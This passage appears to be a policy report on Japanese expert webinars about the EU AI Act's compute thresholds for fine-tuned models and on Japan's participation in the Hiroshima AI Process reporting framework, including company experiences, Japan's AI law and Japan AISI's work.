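At the May webinar, Nemoto calculated that 35,000 hours of training on one A100, a chip made by Nvidia, comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten such chips would take about 145 days. Suppose a Japanese company uses this much compute to fine-tune a model that originally took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and then offers the result in the EU. The company would not normally become a provider, because it has used only about 7% of the original compute and the threshold is a third, or 10^23 FLOP. It would have to run its ten chips for about two years to reach that threshold.

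If the company does not know and cannot estimate the original compute, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, and the company is still below it. For a model with systemic risk, the limit in such cases is a third of 10^25. The stricter May draft set the general-purpose threshold at 10^22 and the limit for modifications at a third of that. The same company's compute would have been six times that limit.

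A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, unless the original model carries systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties apply. If the company is based outside the EU, it must usually appoint a representative there.

The final rule also eases a concern that NEC's Yoshinaga had raised about Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose training compute he put at about 80% of the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold. He feared that a Japanese company might push such a model over the threshold by retraining it and become responsible for the whole model. But crossing the threshold from 80% takes only a quarter of the original compute, which is below the rule's one-third cutoff, so the company would not normally become a provider. In March Jitsuzumi had warned firms not to ignore the Code just because they only fine-tuned models for use in Japan, but the final guidelines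 make that warning look too strong for most of them.

### Does compute measure risk?

Several speakers doubted that it does. Nemoto argued that thresholds in FLOP would shift as chips improved, because Nvidia's H100 performs about six times as many operations per second as the A100 but reportedly trains models only twice as fast. But the formula he presented already corrects for this gap by multiplying a chip's speed by the share of it actually used. He preferred to count a model's parameters and the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, but the draft also allowed companies to calculate FLOP from these numbers.

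Kenta Oono of the AI company Preferred Networks argued that a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models, because with well-prepared data a model with 8 billion parameters can now match an older one with 100 billion. He also questioned whether the compute used to generate synthetic training data should count. He noted that the draft did not mention the compute a model uses when it answers, though using more of it can let a model do more without further training.

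Kudo went further and doubted that either compute or versatility is closely related to the harms the EU wants to prevent, such as weapons development and disinformation. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives, she compared the Act with SB 1047, a Californian bill whose compute threshold drew similar criticism before the governor vetoed the bill.

The Commission concedes in the final guidelines that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. It defends the measure on the grounds that companies can estimate compute fairly easily, and that compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of its training data. That is a reasonable way to decide which models to look at first, but it does not answer Kudo's objection, because a model can be large and versatile without being dangerous.

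The companies were more immediately worried about specialised models, which many Japanese developers make. Oono asked whether a medical language model would count as general-purpose if it could do many medical tasks. The final guidelines exclude narrow models, such as those for playing chess or forecasting the weather, but these are much easier to classify than a medical language model.

### NTT and ABEJA

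The July webinar brought together two companies with opposite approaches. NTT applies one definition of AI risk across its group. According to the second report in Tokyo College's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect* series, Nemoto said in January that NTT prohibits a practice everywhere if Japan, the United States or the EU bans it. Any project that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, or fine-tunes one for that market, counts as high-risk within the group and goes to the holding company's risk manager. NTT tries to block access from the EU to services not meant for that market.

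ABEJA had taken no special measures because Furukawa thought the Act did not apply to it. The company's services are only in Japanese, customers must request a quotation before using them, and it has no office in the EU. He took these criteria from practice under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because he found no clear definition of a service aimed at the EU. He applied the same reasoning to a Japanese language model that ABEJA publishes for free. When Jitsuzumi asked what would happen if EU citizens used ABEJA's services, Furukawa replied that users should take responsibility themselves.

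His argument is stronger for the services than for the free model. Under the Commission's guidelines, published ten days earlier, uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU can count as putting it on the market, even without payment. If someone outside the EU builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the original developer is responsible unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". Publishing a model in Japanese does not obviously exclude the EU, and NTT's blocking comes closer to doing so. The rules might still not apply to ABEJA's model if it is not a general-purpose model, or if ABEJA only modestly modified someone else's. An open-source licence would remove some duties, but not those on copyright and the training summary.

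The December panel had debated how strong the Brussels effect is, and the two companies' responses are relevant to that question. Kyoko Yoshinaga expected the Act to have a weaker effect than the GDPR, because AI start-ups will move to wherever development is easiest. Furukawa agreed, but warned that Japanese companies would still feel some impact. Jitsuzumi expected the Act to spread in another way, as a model for other countries' minimum rules or for what governments require when they buy AI. NTT's worldwide bans are a clear case of the Brussels effect, while ABEJA's response shows that a company selling only in Japan may change nothing. Two companies are too few to show which response is more common, but they suggest that the effect depends heavily on whether a company does business in Europe.

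### Small firms and Japan's influence on the Code

The second draft of the Code gave small and medium-sized firms lighter duties. Nemoto objected that a model's risk has little to do with its developer's size or with whether it is open source. Jitsuzumi thought the draft might favour small firms too much at the expense of copyright holders, which is a difficult issue for a country that exports as much entertainment as Japan. Kudo asked how a firm would cope when it outgrew the exemption and suddenly faced the full rules. She said that by July the drafters had emphasised proportionality because a small firm probably has fewer users and so does less harm if something goes wrong. Rights groups replied that even a small start-up can develop something dangerous. Nemoto's objection is sound for the most serious risks, but much of the Code concerns paperwork, and a firm's size affects how burdensome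 that is.

The organisers often told viewers that Japanese comments could change the Code, and Nemoto believed they had done so. In March he said he could sense their influence in the wording on fine-tuning and small firms, according to the Institute for Future Initiatives. In July he named the same two points as the main successes. Iida of the communications ministry thanked Kudo and Jitsuzumi for helping to restrain excessive regulation.

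The evidence for this is mixed. Nemoto counted an easing of the rules for small firms as a success, although in January he had argued against giving them special treatment. Kudo recalled that the EU side had declared the question of fine-tuning outside the scope of the Code, and that she and others had then pressed for separate guidelines, which the Commission did provide. In the consultation on those guidelines, the Commission did not adopt Nemoto's suggestions about how to calculate compute, and the form had no free-text field where he could question the link between compute and risk.

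Many others also wanted lighter rules, including large American companies with far more influence than the three Japanese experts. The Future Society, a non-profit group that works on AI governance, complained on 10 July that lobbying by such companies had led to major changes in the text after the formal drafting ended. It also said that the drafting process fell short of what participants had been promised. Kudo shared its concern about whistleblower protection, which had been a commitment in earlier drafts but in the final version was only an example of how a company might show compliance. She feared this would send the wrong signal. If The Future Society is right about the late changes, the Japanese experts gained less influence from joining the official drafting than the organisers had hoped.

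### Should Japan have a similar law?

A viewer of the first webinar asked about proposals for an EU-style law in Japan, and all four panellists who answered were against one. Jitsuzumi said a comprehensive law cannot keep up with such a young industry. He thought AI mostly increases existing kinds of risk, so Japan should apply its existing laws until AI creates new kinds or comes close to self-aware "strong AI". Furukawa saw no justification for regulating an act only when someone uses AI to commit it. If false information is harmful, for instance, it is harmful whoever produces it. Kyoko Yoshinaga feared a broad law would discourage companies from taking risks in development. She preferred general guidelines with binding rules for particular sectors, and noted that Japan had already amended its laws on financial instruments and digital platforms to deal with AI.

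Kudo agreed that existing laws could cover most uses, but said Japan had no adequate system for companies and authorities to share information about serious incidents involving advanced models. If the government created one, she argued, it should do so through legislation, in keeping with the rule of law. The other panellists wanted to wait for new risks to appear, but a government may not recognise these in time if companies don't have to report what goes wrong.

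In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for such information, requesting further details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The Act and the Code in December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission,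 sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

The Code remains voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. The signatories have set up a taskforce under the AI Office to apply it consistently.

Murakami's expectation of looser regulation came true for another part of the Act. An amending law in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2028 for others, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The same law banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and brought the number of prohibited practices to nine, according to the European Commission's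 *AI Act* page.

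## Events on the Hiroshima AI Process, 2025 and 2026

On 28 July 2025, the day of the fifth EU webinar, the same hosts also held a webinar on a voluntary reporting scheme that Japan had helped to create. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to use the scheme to publish reports on how they follow the code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The July webinar and a longer event in November covered how to write such a report and why a company would publish one.

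### How the reporting framework works

The code consists of 11 actions. During Italy's G7 presidency in 2024, the OECD helped turn them into a questionnaire of 39 items in seven sections. Organisations answer in English, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. Some of the companies that might report also helped to shape the questions, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI, according to Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025). Slides by the same three researchers, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), set out the technical work behind each section:

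| Section | Technical work involved |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | Red-teaming and other attack tests before release |
| 2. Risk management and information security | Tests in isolated environments, protection of the model against theft |
| 3. Transparency reporting | Publishing test results, capabilities, limits and suitable uses |
| 4. Organisational governance and incident management | None listed |
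| 5. Content authentication and provenance | Watermarks, metadata or digital signatures that identify AI-generated content |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | New test methods, research on bias, disinformation and robustness |
| 7. Human and global interests | None listed |

Each organisation decides how much to disclose. It can write "not applicable" or describe its plans for anything it has not yet done. The OECD expects annual updates and does not assess the content of the answers.

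The first 19 reports under the Hiroshima AI Process appeared in April 2025. Seven came from Japan, six from the United States and the rest from Germany, Canada, South Korea, Romania and Israel. The participants included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a Korean preparatory school. By December 2025, 24 organisations in eight countries had reported, according to the Institute for Future Initiatives, and Japan had more participating companies than any other country.

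The OECD counts 25 reports for 2025. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's web page *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, and organisations submitted 31 reports under it between June and September, according to the OECD's November 2026 blog post *Inside AI risk management*. Adding the two figures would be wrong, because the OECD invites organisations to report again each year.

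### The July webinar and the interview study

Tokyo College's notice for the July webinar, *What is the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework?* (2025), invited small firms and companies that operate only in Japan as well as global ones. Perset of the OECD introduced the framework by video. Ema then chaired a panel with Haruki Kojima of Microsoft Japan, Miho Naganuma of NEC, Oono of Preferred Networks, Iida, Kudo and Jitsuzumi. She asked why companies had joined, how they should deal with Japan's new AI law and what was wrong with the framework. Ema suggested in her slides, *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは？* (2025), that the framework could become the de facto standard for AI disclosure in Japan.

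Ema also presented the results of a study she carried out with Kudo and Jitsuzumi. In April and May 2025 they had interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations, for 30 to 45 minutes each. Most had drafted their organisation's answers, and they spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity. On 3 June most of them met officials and academics at the university to discuss the results. Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese and the other four were Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google, so the study provides little evidence about small firms abroad. Anthropic had joined the list of interviewed organisations by mid-July.

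The companies were writing for five different audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own staff. This helps explain why one report ran to about 10 pages and another to about 60. Many interviewees could not tell whether a question was about one AI model or the whole company's policy, or whether a company that both develops and uses AI should answer as a developer or a user. Companies that sell to other businesses had documents for their clients but little practice in explaining themselves to consumers. Several Japanese companies struggled to persuade their own departments, and the deadline fell at the end of their financial year in March.

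However, the vagueness of the term "advanced AI systems" had the advantage of letting companies also report on small language models and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

At the June meeting the three researchers showed a sample ranking of the reports, and some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues largely took their side. They argued that crude scores would discourage companies from taking part, and that those that stayed would try to improve their scores rather than their transparency. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The objectors had an interest in not being ranked. Their argument is convincing against scores for length or the number of practices claimed, but weaker against scores that rest on checked evidence. Investors and customers also need some way to compare companies.

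The study ended with proposals to three groups:

- **Reporting organisations** should name their main audience at the start of the report.
- **The OECD and the G7 governments** should remove overlapping questions, offer guidance and make the framework better known, for example with a logo and an annual summit in Hiroshima.
- **Audit firms, rating agencies and the press** should avoid simple rankings. Any external audits should take place outside the framework.

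A fourth group, the AI safety institutes, had heard proposals for its own role on 18 July, ten days before the webinar. Japan AISI's *Future Developments of HAIP* records that Japan AISI and its Canadian counterpart hosted a side event in Vancouver at a meeting of the institutes' international network. Ema, who was affiliated with Japan AISI, and her colleagues recommended that the institutes advise companies before and after they report, supply templates and tutorials, and spread good practice. Under their plan, authorities and courts would act against deceptive reports, while journalists, researchers and civil society would expose false claims.

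The plan has two weak points. An institute that helped write a report is badly placed to criticise it later, and outsiders may not notice a false claim because they rarely see the tests a company describes.

### The handbook

The event on 27 November 2025 was about the practical work. The July hosts organised it with the Japan Deep Learning Association. Tokyo College's notice, *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2025), listed about 50 places. The first half was also streamed online. The second half was a closed session in which company representatives discussed governance in their organisations.

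Iida said in his opening remarks that ABEJA and Hitachi had recently joined the first seven Japanese companies. He acknowledged that reporting in English was a considerable burden for the companies, and thanked Ema's group for writing a handbook in Japanese.

The first part of the handbook, for executives, explains why AI governance matters and what a company gains by reporting. The second part, for the employees who do the work, covers how to put a team together, what to discuss at its meetings and how much time to allow. It draws on the interviews with companies that had already reported. An accompanying Excel worksheet gives a model answer to each question, drawn from published reports, and has spaces for the person responsible and a deadline, so that a coordinator can send it to the departments.

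In the foreword, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) hope that organisations will treat AI governance "not as paperwork, but as a living culture". A flyer for the handbook from the Institute for Future Initiatives promotes reporting on more practical grounds, saying that it is not legally binding, requires no audit, and is open to small firms with minimal preparation. Model answers save such firms time, but they make it easier to submit a report that is only paperwork.

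### What the eight companies said

Next, eight companies that had submitted reports each had one minute to speak. Kudo, who moderated, asked three of them about their motives, three about the benefits and two about their methods. Some also named drawbacks, though they didn't have to.

Naganuma said that NEC had joined the pilot in 2024 because it expected the framework to influence Japanese policy and wanted industry to have a say from the design stage. NEC also wanted a common language for reporting across countries. Shinichi Kudo of SoftBank said that generative AI had spread faster than attention to its safety and transparency, and that his company hoped to raise awareness among its own staff too. Furukawa of ABEJA joined largely because Ema had asked him.

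**Benefits.** Nemoto said more global companies were consulting NTT and more institutional investors in Japan and abroad were making enquiries. Akitsugu Ito of Rakuten found that departments working separately on AI came to understand what the others were doing, and that many of the company's existing IT controls would also work for AI. Kojima valued a shared vocabulary for discussions with the many firms that build on one another's AI. Furukawa, who had handled AI governance alone at ABEJA since 2020, noticed things he had overlooked.

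**Difficulties.** Furukawa sometimes found the questions on risk unclear, especially where they used the terms "tier" and "unreasonable risk". At Fujitsu, Momoko Hosono had to coordinate the research, ethics, quality and security departments and the overseas offices, which all had different priorities. To save time, Koichi Takagi, who coordinated KDDI's report, replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name and had ChatGPT draft the answers, which colleagues then checked.

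The internal benefits are the best supported, because the interview study found them too. The enquiries NTT received are weaker evidence. Nemoto connected them with the company's talks at events and similar publicity, so the report itself may have contributed little to them.

KDDI's shortcut worked because, as Takagi explained, a report mostly rearranges information that a company has already published. This makes the information easier to find and compare but reveals little that is new. According to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026), Mitsuhiro Hishida, who had helped to draft the Hiroshima documents at the communications ministry, was delighted that companies saw the work as adding to their corporate value. However, all eight companies had chosen to report, and companies that had decided against it would have been a better test of whether reporting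 is worth the effort.

### How far voluntary reports can be trusted

Ema called a report one of the necessary conditions for trust, because organisations must explain to society what AI they develop and how they govern it. She also warned against assuming that completing the questionnaire makes a company safe. Her argument shows that some explanation is necessary, but not that it has to be a report under this framework. She acknowledged that many companies already publish reports on social responsibility, but argued for the framework because companies don't yet know what to disclose about AI and can work it out together.

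Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University and president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, was more sceptical. He was uneasy that the strongest companies dominate the technology while weaker players such as the EU and Japan lead on the rules. He said that if one company eventually wins the race, nothing guarantees that it will follow those rules.

Ema replied that the great value of a voluntary community is that its members choose to take part and support one another. That is true of the members, but Kurihara was worried about a company that has no need to join. The benefits that the eight companies described support his concern. Enquiries from investors, influence on policy and a common language with partners matter to a company that depends on other people's goodwill, but a dominant company depends on it less.

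Some of the strongest developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have nevertheless reported. Meta helped to shape the questionnaire but was not among the first 19 to answer it. The developers' reports only partly answer Kurihara's point, because describing existing practice requires little sacrifice from a company. The test of his point would be whether companies followed the code when doing so meant giving up an advantage over competitors.

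Kurihara also expected people to start delegating judgement to AI, which would then change them. He thought Japan might be more ready than Western societies to accept and debate this, though he offered no evidence for the cultural difference. He also thought Japan could gain a "keystone" role by designing its own reliable AI.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) assessed the first round of reports for the Washington think tank Brookings in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, drawing on the submissions, a stakeholder survey and interviews. Like the Tokyo study, they found that the flexible format brought in varied organisations and helped them internally, but left it unclear whom the reports were for. The format also made the reports hard to compare. ABEJA's has 10 pages, Hitachi's 18 and Amazon's 23. Because audits are not yet common, readers mostly have to trust the information companies provide.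 Brookings recommends stronger verification. Ema and colleagues agreed that accuracy matters, but wanted audits kept separate from the framework.

Version 2.0 deals with the first of these two problems. It distinguishes organisations that develop models from those that build applications and those that only use AI, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to its role. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers.

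OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, shows that 26 of the 31 reporting organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of these have specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight describe assessing an agent together with the tools, data and systems it can reach. This gap would have been harder to see in the 2025 reports. The figures are still self-reported, and because tick boxes are easy to count, they make it easier to produce the rankings that companies feared.

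### Japan's AI law

Takahiro Sumitomo of the Cabinet Office opened the November event by describing the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, which parliament had passed in May. The act came fully into force in September 2025, when the government set up an AI Strategy Headquarters. Officials were writing a national AI Basic Plan and guidelines with help from expert panels, in which he said Ema played a central role. The public could comment on the outline of the plan. One of its four principles was that Japan should lead in AI governance and make AI more trustworthy. Sumitomo said the government wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and stressed that it must carry out its plans as well as write them. The government has since published the plan, with an English version.

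The law has no penalties. According to Ema, Article 13 commits the government to issuing guidelines in keeping with international norms. Under Article 16, the government gathers information, analyses cases in which the misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. Companies are expected to cooperate with its enquiries. This partly provides the system for sharing information about incidents that Kudo called for in December 2024, but Ema's summary includes no duty to report an incident before the government asks.

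The notice for the July webinar described the law as explicitly aligned with the Hiroshima process, but the wording Ema quoted from the official outline refers only to international norms. In November she said that a Hiroshima report does not amount to compliance with the law but helps a company prepare for what it may have to disclose.

### Japan AISI's tasks

Murakami closed the first half in November by describing Japan AISI's work. Twelve ministries and agencies support it, and the Information-technology Promotion Agency acts as its secretariat. She saw its main task as collecting and sharing information on AI safety and showing companies which guidance to use. Japan AISI had contributed to the government's guidelines for AI businesses, written guidance on red-teaming and on governance within companies, and released its methods for evaluating AI models as open source.

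She found the discussion of AI safety rather abstract and wanted to make it more concrete by going sector by sector. Insurers, for example, face some AI risks that other industries do not, and she argued that they should share what they know about these risks rather than compete over it. Japan AISI had begun with working groups on healthcare and robotics, and had added others on data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a system meets a standard). It was looking for more staff, including people on loan from companies and universities.

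In January 2026, the institute and the Cabinet Office organised a forum in Hiroshima, with the institute's working groups again on the programme. Japan AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ* (2026) also lists sessions on Japan's AI policy, safety work in companies and the institutes of other countries, followed by a closed meeting on the second day.

### The Hiroshima process in 2026

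The November event is the latest recorded AI governance event from the Institute or Tokyo College. In 2026, governments and the OECD organised further meetings on the Hiroshima process. In February, the OECD, Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and Microsoft held a discussion in New Delhi on how voluntary reports can complement national policies, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*.

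The Hiroshima Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process, held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo in March. In November, Iida had hoped the meeting would bring the reporting framework to more countries and eventually to companies around the world. Terakawa writes in *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process* that the group had 56 members in May 2025 and that 66 countries took part in the March meeting.

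On 16 March the group announced an action plan for the following year. *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the plan as a set of activities that governments, companies and other organisations have volunteered to carry out. The OECD, the ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry are to run workshops on the reporting framework. A larger set of participants, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NTT and the governments of Egypt and Singapore, is to share knowledge about governance and transparency. The Japanese ministry, Singapore's media development authority and the Korean preparatory school are to study how the framework fits with national rules.

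When version 2.0 launched in Paris on 28 May, more than 50 organisations had promised to report, including ABEJA, Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank (OECD, 2026). Organisations had submitted 31 reports by September, well short of that number, but they have until 15 January 2027 to be included in the OECD's next analysis.
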